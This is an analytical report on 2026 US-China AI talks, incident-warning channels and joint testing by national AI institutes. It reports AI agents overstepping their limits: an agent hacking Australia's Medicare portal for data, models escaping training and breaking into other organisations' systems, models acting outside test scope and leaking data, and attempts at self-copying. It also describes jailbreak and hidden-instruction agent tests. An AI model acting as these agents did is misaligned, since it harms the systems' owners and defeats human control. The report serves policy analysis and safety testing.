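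The two presidents met on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Afterwards, Trump told NBC that both leaders had a strong interest in super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The headline calls this an agreement, but Trump's words show only that both leaders liked the idea of guardrails, not that they committed to creating any.

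The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

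These versions would have different effects. A rule for "any" military decision would cover warships' defensive guns, some of which can already fire at incoming missiles automatically. A rule for launching major operations would not cover those guns, and might also let an AI system choose targets once a human had started the operation. The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a thousand targets at once is involved but may have examined none of them.

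On its narrowest reading, the understanding might not require the United States to change anything, because Pentagon policy already requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The understanding could still be useful if it committed China to something similar, but that would require Beijing to give an account that matches Bessent's.

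Press reports of the Chinese position are more general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he called for the two countries to address AI security risks. Xi had used the phrase about human control at the White House in September, when he was referring to AI in general. The phrase is consistent with a military understanding but does not confirm one. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

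The Lima statement is therefore narrower but firmer than the Shenzhen understanding. It identifies one decision, and both governments published it. The main evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has no authority over the military. Ten days before the interview, Bessent had said he expected an exchange of testing methods, but coverage of the interview does not mention one.

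### Whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met

It is unclear whether the Dialogue has held a session since September. The fact sheet included a promise of an exchange by November, and the Express Tribune reported that the first talks would take place that month. The Korea Times interpreted the promised exchange as the Shenzhen summit itself. If a conversation between the presidents counts as the exchange, they met the deadline.

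If the Dialogue means a meeting of officials with their own agenda, there appears to be no public report of one as of early December 2026. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two presidents created in Beijing in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Officials might have met on AI without announcing it, but they had little reason to hide a routine first session that both governments had promised.

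A delay of this length would not be unusual. The Board of Trade took six months to meet, and officials met in Geneva six months after the Woodside summit. But the Geneva talks took place as promised and then stopped, so even if new talks begin, they may not continue.

The choice of officials may also slow the Dialogue. Bessent has been its main American spokesman, and He Lifeng was leading a trade delegation when the two met in New York. Neither runs an AI testing institute. A serious exchange on testing would need to include CAISI and, because China has no equivalent government body, probably Chinese university researchers and company staff.

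### Chip controls, copied models and trade

Sceptics regard the summits as theatre, and the events around the Shenzhen meeting gave them plenty of examples. Ng describes hand-holding, a brief hug and Xi's decision to greet Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the hardware.

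Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, so these controls limit what Chinese developers can build. They slow Chinese frontier AI more than anything the presidents have agreed to in their talks. From Beijing's point of view, the United States proposes to manage AI's risks jointly while trying to stop China from catching up. Chinese officials made this complaint in Geneva in 2024, and Xi returned to the theme at the White House, saying the two countries should not "guard against each other".

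Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Separating the two is reasonable for military decisions, because a country can require a human to approve an attack without slowing its AI research. The argument is weaker for testing, because a government that shows how it tests a model also reveals something about what the model can do and where its safeguards fail, which a rival could use.

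Accusations of copying make that problem worse. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one to give it some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports accusations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax wrongly distilled American models to make cheaper products with fewer safety guardrails. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, warning that distillation and loopholes in chip controls could leave Chinese laboratories only months behind.

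Such accusations give the governments another reason to talk, since a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But they also make American companies less willing to let Chinese experts near their models or testing methods. The most realistic subjects for early talks are therefore ones that require little disclosure, such as a warning about an attack already under way. The incident channel, on which the governments made the most progress, is one of these.

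Trump's opposition to global rules does not necessarily mean that his talks with Xi are for show, because a government can consistently refuse worldwide rules and still exchange warnings with its main rival. Two days before he met Xi in September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. In Shenzhen, he again spoke against regulation that would suppress the technology. China wants the United Nations to play a central role, but Guo welcomed the bilateral talks while repeating that position.

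Trump's remarks do more damage to the Dialogue's mandate. Officials negotiate on their leader's authority, and Trump had called fears about AI a hoax earlier in September. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether he would support a limit that Bessent had negotiated. Bessent's broad plans for the Dialogue are hard to reconcile with Trump's wish to leave AI where it is, and the president's view will prevail if they conflict.

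Still, the summits produced too much follow-up to be only theatre. Officials met in Geneva because the presidents had told them to at Woodside, and the agreement in Beijing led to preparatory talks and then to an incident channel that both governments confirmed. Analysts quoted by CBS News found no major breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Shenzhen meeting is also significant because China went ahead with it despite the new chip controls, whereas it had cancelled other talks in 2022.

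The wider relationship protects the AI talks for now, because both presidents want a trade deal and neither wants AI to spoil it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two countries might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. But the AI talks then depend on negotiations over tariffs and soybeans, and could suffer if those fail. The presidents may also be able to offer each other less than they would like. A US House committee has advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the changing politics in Washington as another test of the relationship.

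The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but according to AsiaOne its future still seemed to depend on a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff cuts were also unfinished, so the presidents would again have to fit AI in among the trade disputes.

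## Channels for warning another government of an AI incident

The clearest result of the 2026 US-China talks on AI was an agreement to set up an incident channel, a line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. An American official might use it to tell Beijing that an AI agent from an American laboratory has broken into a Chinese power company's network, that nobody ordered it to, and that engineers are trying to stop the agent. The Chinese government could then protect its systems, and would have some reason not to treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

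An incident channel has to work at any hour, even if the two governments have stopped talking about everything else, whereas a general dialogue follows a timetable and covers subjects chosen in advance. The channel also differs from a company's duty to report, such as the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, because a developer can be fined for breaking that duty, while neither government on an incident channel can punish the other for staying silent. However, a government cannot pass on a warning about an incident that its own companies have kept to themselves.

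### What the two governments have to settle

In an interview for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said a working channel needs designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. Governments have dealt with similar problems in nuclear agreements, which offer some models.

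Governments must decide who may send a warning. A message from a president carries the most authority, but aides must first persuade the president that the incident deserves one. A technical agency can move faster, although the other side may doubt that it speaks for its government. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually used both levels, agreeing in 1987 to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to the hotline between their leaders. These offices in Washington and Moscow are staffed day and night and exchange notices of missile launches and other events in fixed formats. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

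It is hard to decide how severe an AI incident must be before one government warns another. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Officials can usually recognise such an event, but AI incidents vary much more. A threshold based on damage, such as deaths or a hospital losing its records, would leave out an AI agent that broke into a foreign ministry's computers and did nothing there. A threshold based on behaviour, such as an agent acting outside its developer's control on someone else's computers, would cover that case but could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them closely.

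The closest model for the contents of a warning is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident, and then supply information that helps others limit the harm. A state sending an AI warning would similarly need to identify the affected systems, explain how the agent got in, and report whether the agent or any copies are still running. It should also say whether any part of its government ordered the activity.

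A warning is useless if it doesn't reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A channel for AI incidents therefore needs a duty officer who acknowledges each message within a fixed time and knows whom to call next. That limit should probably be a matter of minutes, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage to a network overnight.

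Governments also need rules on what the receiver may do with the information. The receiver will want to pass technical details to the companies at risk, but the sender will want to know whether they might also reach newspapers, a court or an intelligence agency. Cybersecurity teams already mark messages with colours that show how widely a recipient may share them, and an AI channel could borrow that system. Between rival governments, the markings would be hard to enforce against an intelligence agency.

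### What Washington and Beijing have published

In New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He described it as a channel for communication, not anything like a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks.

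Six days later, Beijing confirmed the channel in almost the same words as Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts. The White House described a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council described one for "AI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same agreement that day. The two governments have therefore accepted the same sentence apart from that term, but it gives almost no details of the agreement.

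Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Chinese text defines an incident or includes the national security threshold from Bessent's proposal. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes the missing definition in the fact sheet. Even if China accepted the threshold, the two governments could interpret it differently, because Chinese officials use "national security" to include the Communist Party's political control. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). A Chinese official might therefore want a warning about an American model that spreads political material in China, while an American official would probably regard that material as free speech.

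It is also unclear how far the governments have got. Both had announced the channel by 26 September, yet Brown reported a week later that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. Most likely, the leaders had approved the idea but officials still had to write the procedure. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent again said only that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. A week after that, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do afterwards.

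Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Officials could use that plan to fill in the details. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open. They may have settled more in private, and they have good reasons to keep a duty officer's number secret. They have less reason to hide the threshold, since companies would need to know which incidents to report to their own government.

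The published texts also mention no role for companies, although Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element. He thought the governments could easily set up the mechanism but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

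### When governments used their hotlines

The best-known crisis line grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. American officials once needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding to set up a direct link, which opened that August. They treated the memorandum as binding, although agreements with that title often are not.

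The link was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. Its first major use came in June 1967, when Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the link to tell Kosygin why. The Soviet navy, which had ships nearby, might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

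The United States has had trouble reaching Beijing in a crisis, even with a direct line. The two countries set one up between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States called it an accident. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton until a week after the bombing.

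Something similar happened in February 2023, although the two defence ministries had set up their own telephone link in 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

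The equipment worked in both Chinese cases, and the difference from 1967 was partly political. In 1967 the two superpowers backed opposite sides in a war between other countries, and each wanted to avoid being drawn in. The United States had just bombed a Chinese embassy in 1999 and shot down a Chinese aircraft in 2023, and refusing to talk was one way for Beijing to protest. Some Chinese strategists also distrust crisis lines in principle, because they think a reliable one would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

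Whether the message was written or spoken probably mattered too. A leader who takes a call has already made a small concession and may have to respond before colleagues have agreed on a position. A written message arrives whether or not the leader wants to talk, and officials can study it before they reply. It is unclear from these few cases how much this mattered, because the written line that worked was with Moscow and the telephone lines that failed were with Beijing.

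An AI incident could easily resemble the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, after which an American request for a call went unanswered. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese network, the United States would again be contacting a government that its own side had just harmed, and China might again not take the call. A written notice to a duty officer, who only has to acknowledge it, is more likely to get through.

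### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 is a good test of what a warning channel could do, because the delays are unusually well documented. In November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent's breach of a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these messages.

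The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
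| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

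No channel would have shortened the first 54 days by much, because apparently nobody could have sent a warning until OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Better monitoring inside the company would have helped during this period.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. A channel between governments could have helped only if the American government had known about the incident, and the June executive order does not require developers to report incidents. If OpenAI had told the American government on 12 August, and it had warned Australia that day, the prime minister's office would have learned of the incident about 38 days earlier. Most of that gain would have come from OpenAI's report, which the channel would only have passed on.

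A warning channel alone would have made the most difference after 10 September. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Services Australia didn't begin to validate the report until after the weekend that followed. The news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. A national duty officer could have told all of them on the first day, which would have saved nine of the 92 days.

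The incident might not have counted as a national security event if judged only by its damage. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" that let a model run instructions on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and create a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Although the damage was minor, the agent's behaviour was serious because it had broken into a foreign government's computer without anyone telling it to. The case therefore supports a threshold that covers behaviour as well as damage.

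A first notice may also understate the problem. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that by 24 September, three other government systems were potentially compromised. A channel should therefore require the sender to update a warning as it learns more. The tabled messages show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing on a rule about publicity.

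Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the hack in a speech at the United Nations. He said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right to complain to OpenAI, because the company was responsible for most of the delay after it found the breach. The Australian government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027, which could require developers to report directly to it. Smaller countries might struggle to enforce such a law. They would gain more if the United States required developers to report to it and set up a channel for passing those reports on.

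### What a warning gives away

The main objection to a channel between rivals is that a warning reveals too much. A government that reports an escaped agent admits that one of its leading companies lost control of it. The government also tells its rival roughly what the agent can do and perhaps which flaw the agent used, which the rival could exploit elsewhere before anyone fixes it. Former American officials have given Beijing some reason to worry about this. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they support AI safety talks partly because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

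A warning channel can reduce the risk that a government mistakes an accident for an attack, but a warning might be false. A government that has hacked its rival could use the channel to blame an escaped AI agent and offer to help clean up. The rival would then have to decide whether to believe it, probably without seeing the developer's logs.

Sun argues that the mechanism can work despite general mistrust because it rests on shared vulnerability and does not require strategic trust. Events in 2026 support his claim that the vulnerability is shared. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a large group of OpenAI models escaped from training in July and broke into the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations that month. Evaluators later found that Gemini,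 from Google, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had acted outside the intended scope of safety tests.

Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped Beijing see how powerful the technology was. He had an interest in presenting China as newly worried, since he was trying to persuade it to accept a notification system. Still, Beijing would presumably want to hear early about a Chinese model leaking Chinese data to an American company.

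A government that conceals an incident also risks another country discovering it first. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. It then had to explain both the accident and its silence. In an AI incident, the victim of an unexplained intrusion may retaliate. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for warnings and responses, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

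The case for warning another government is strongest when an AI agent has already reached that country's systems, because the victim may find the intrusion anyway and the sender can help without describing the model in any detail. OpenAI's late email to Services Australia gave the agency enough information to find the flaw and almost none about how the agent worked. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

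The objection is much stronger for an incident that stays inside a laboratory. If a model tries to copy itself and engineers stop it, the rival government has no damage to discover, and a report would reveal a new ability and a failure of control. Warnings about these near misses may be the most useful, because the same thing could soon happen in the other country's laboratories. But a government has little to lose by keeping quiet about them, so an incident channel will probably carry few such warnings.

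## Agreements between national AI institutes and joint testing

A government that cannot count on warnings from others must test new models itself or learn from someone who has tested them. Few countries have enough specialists to do all the testing alone, so national AI institutes agree to share the work, usually in non-binding memoranda.

### What one institute can give another

An institute can offer a partner five main things. A memorandum can deliver the first three, but the other two depend partly or wholly on the developer.

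| What an institute can share | What sharing depends on |
|---|---|
| Test methods | The two institutes, and secrecy rules for the most sensitive tasks |
| Software | Nothing further, if the software is open source |
| Staff | The two governments, including security clearances |
| Results | The institute's contract with the developer, and national law |
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer's consent |

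Test methods include the tasks, their instructions and the grading rules. Institutes keep some tasks private even from friendly outsiders, because a task that leaks onto the internet can end up in a model's training data. The model may then do well on that task from memory.

Testing software is the easiest thing for institutes to share. UK AISI made its testing program, Inspect, open source in April 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools such as a command line, grades the answers and records each step. Institutes that use it do not have to write their own software for this, and can rerun each other's tests from the same code. Singapore offers a similar program called Moonshot.

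Test results can be hard to share because a developer that opens an unreleased model to testers usually wants a contract first, and the contract may restrict who else can see the findings. Access is harder to share than results, because testers normally reach a closed model through the developer's servers and never hold a copy. A second institute therefore needs the developer's permission, and the developer's home government may object. The White House did so in September 2026, and its request interrupted AISI's access for 17 days. None of these restrictions apply once a developer has published a model's weights.

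### The UK-US memorandum of April 2024

Britain and the United States signed the first important agreement of this kind on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. The signatories were Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. The US Department of Commerce said the partnership would take effect immediately.

According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing models, work together on research and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information across all their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". This gives developers a good deal of control over what is shared, since a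 confidentiality clause in a company's contract with one institute can stop that institute from sharing a finding with the other.

AISI's announcement described an agreement to "share model access", but the published summary contains no such promise. The institutes could not have kept one without the developers' cooperation.

The institutes began sharing results within three months. Anthropic's model card for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, says that AISI tested a near-final version and shared its results with the American institute. The post suggests that AISI may have had only shallow access and might have missed abilities that users with more time would find. The American institute gained its own access that August by signing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes could then test an unreleased model side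 by side, which was more than the memorandum had promised.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) first jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, so the work was only partly joint, but the two helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings, according to their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave their initial findings to the developer before release and published a report together afterwards.

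The institutes compared each new model with several that were already public. In the table, the figure in brackets is the score of the best of those models.

| Subject | Tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US | 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber, UK | Apprentice-level tasks, from a set of 47 | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| AI development, US | Improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
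| Software engineering, UK | Private tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning, UK | Private tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The cyber challenges were mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's experts rated its challenges by the skill a person would need, and "apprentice" meant someone with one to three years of professional experience. The American score for AI development measures how much the agent improved a model, not the share of tasks it completed. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the agent matched the best improvement by humans.

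In biology, the American institute tested Claude on practical research questions. The model did significantly worse than human experts on most of them, but sometimes better than experts when it could use bioinformatics software, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

Both institutes also tested Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used public jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute added its own jailbreaks and also got past the safeguards routinely. This was probably the most useful finding for Anthropic, because a successful jailbreak shows the developer what to repair.

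The institutes did not test o1's safeguards because the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release. That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so testers modified their software to help it recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher. Specialists from the National Security Agency and three other US government bodies helped with the tests.

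The institutes published their findings 28 days after release for Claude and 13 days after release for o1. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but not the results. The developers could act on the findings before release, but outsiders could not tell whether they had.

In cyber tests of o1, the American institute found the model ten percentage points ahead of the best older model, while the British institute found it ten points behind. The results most likely differed because the institutes used different tasks. In the American set, o1 solved everything that any older model had solved plus three more challenges, all in cryptography. The British tasks concentrated on other skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who read only one of the two results would have misjudged the model, which is a good argument for having two institutes test it.

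### Joint testing after 2024

The two institutes do not appear to have published another joint test of an unreleased American model. Both changed their names and priorities in 2025. They kept testing the same companies' models, but under separate arrangements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each institute, under its own agreement, tested several versions of the company's defence against jailbreaks before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In spring 2026, AISI published its own assessments of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

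When two institutes test separately, one can carry on if the other loses access, and neither has to wait for the other's approval to publish. But they duplicate some work, and outsiders find it harder to compare their results.

The UK AISI and CAISI worked together publicly again in July 2026, assessing the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

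One of their tests was a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test with 41 flaws from the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

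The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, the joint test was quick and useful. It was also politically easier than jointly testing an unreleased American model, because neither government had to ask an American company for anything.

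### Britain and Canada

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with Canada in May 2024, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul. The two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026 with a three-part announcement, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

The first aims to make the two countries' security standards for AI compatible. The second covers sharing information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The third is technical cooperation between the institutes, which will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to test them. The institutes will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

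"Explore" is a weak commitment, and the word also appears in the UK-US memorandum, signed two and a half years earlier, in reference to staff exchanges. The renewal commits neither country to a joint test and does not mention access to models. Canada has gained a useful promise of more information from an institute that tests frontier models before release, but it depends on what Britain is free to share.

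The Five Eyes are the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared secrets since the Second World War. They already have secure networks, vetted staff and common rules for handling documents. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, these channels would give it a safer way than ordinary email to send the details to the Canadian government.

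Intelligence channels also have drawbacks for sharing findings. By long custom, a country may not pass on intelligence without the consent of the country that supplied it, so Britain could not use these channels to give Canada an American finding that Washington wanted to withhold. AISI would also still be bound by its contracts with developers. And a report sent between intelligence services may never reach the scientists at the Canadian institute who would know how to use it, unless they have the right clearance.

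Canada's institute argued for openness where possible in a 2026 article, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The institute recommended that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons and details of working jailbreaks. The renewed partnership roughly follows this division, sharing methods through ordinary exchanges and dangerous material through secret channels.

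Britain has made similar arrangements with other countries. In May 2026, AISI agreed to work with the Australian institute on testing practice and to share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security the following month.

### The Network

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair.

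In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the national institutes renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of changing priorities and names Britain as coordinator. The American institute had dropped the word "safety" from its own name six months earlier, which was probably not a coincidence. The narrower name describes the work fairly well, since the Network studies how to test models and has no power to examine a model or hold back its release.

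The United States remains a member of the Network and has a lot of influence over its methods. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) noted that the consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST also said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their main product of the year, a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on draft guidance from NIST and covers tests that a computer can run and grade. It tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, to try out prompts on questions other than those used for the reported results, and to keep full records.

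This advice is sensible, but the guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for frontier models: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. The members have so far agreed on the part of testing where agreement was easiest, and they plan to turn to agents next.

### The joint exercises

The Network's joint exercises serve more to practise testing than to inspect particular models. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. They found that small changes in method could change the results substantially.

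The second joint test followed in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes checked how well two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, kept to safety rules in ten languages.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and again involved everyone but the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The exercise dealt with agents and had two parts.

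Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. In a third kind, the request was innocent but careless, such as asking the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

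Human annotators then judged whether the agent had passed. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models are less safe when working as agents than in conversation.

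The larger model passed 46% of cases on average, but annotators failed agents for refusing an innocent task or being unable to use their tools, as well as for doing harm. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The low scores therefore reflect both harmful behaviour and a lack of ability. A more capable version of the same agent might do more damage without refusing more often.

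The institutes also used two other models to grade the agents, since human graders are slow and expensive. The grading models disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both models classed the request as innocent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that such models cannot yet reliably replace human graders.

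AISI led the second part, on cyberattacks. Testers from Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two public sets of challenges, Cybench and Intercode, changing one setting at a time to see its effect. The United States did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, which ran on Britain's Inspect software, so some cooperation continued through shared software without a meeting or a memorandum.

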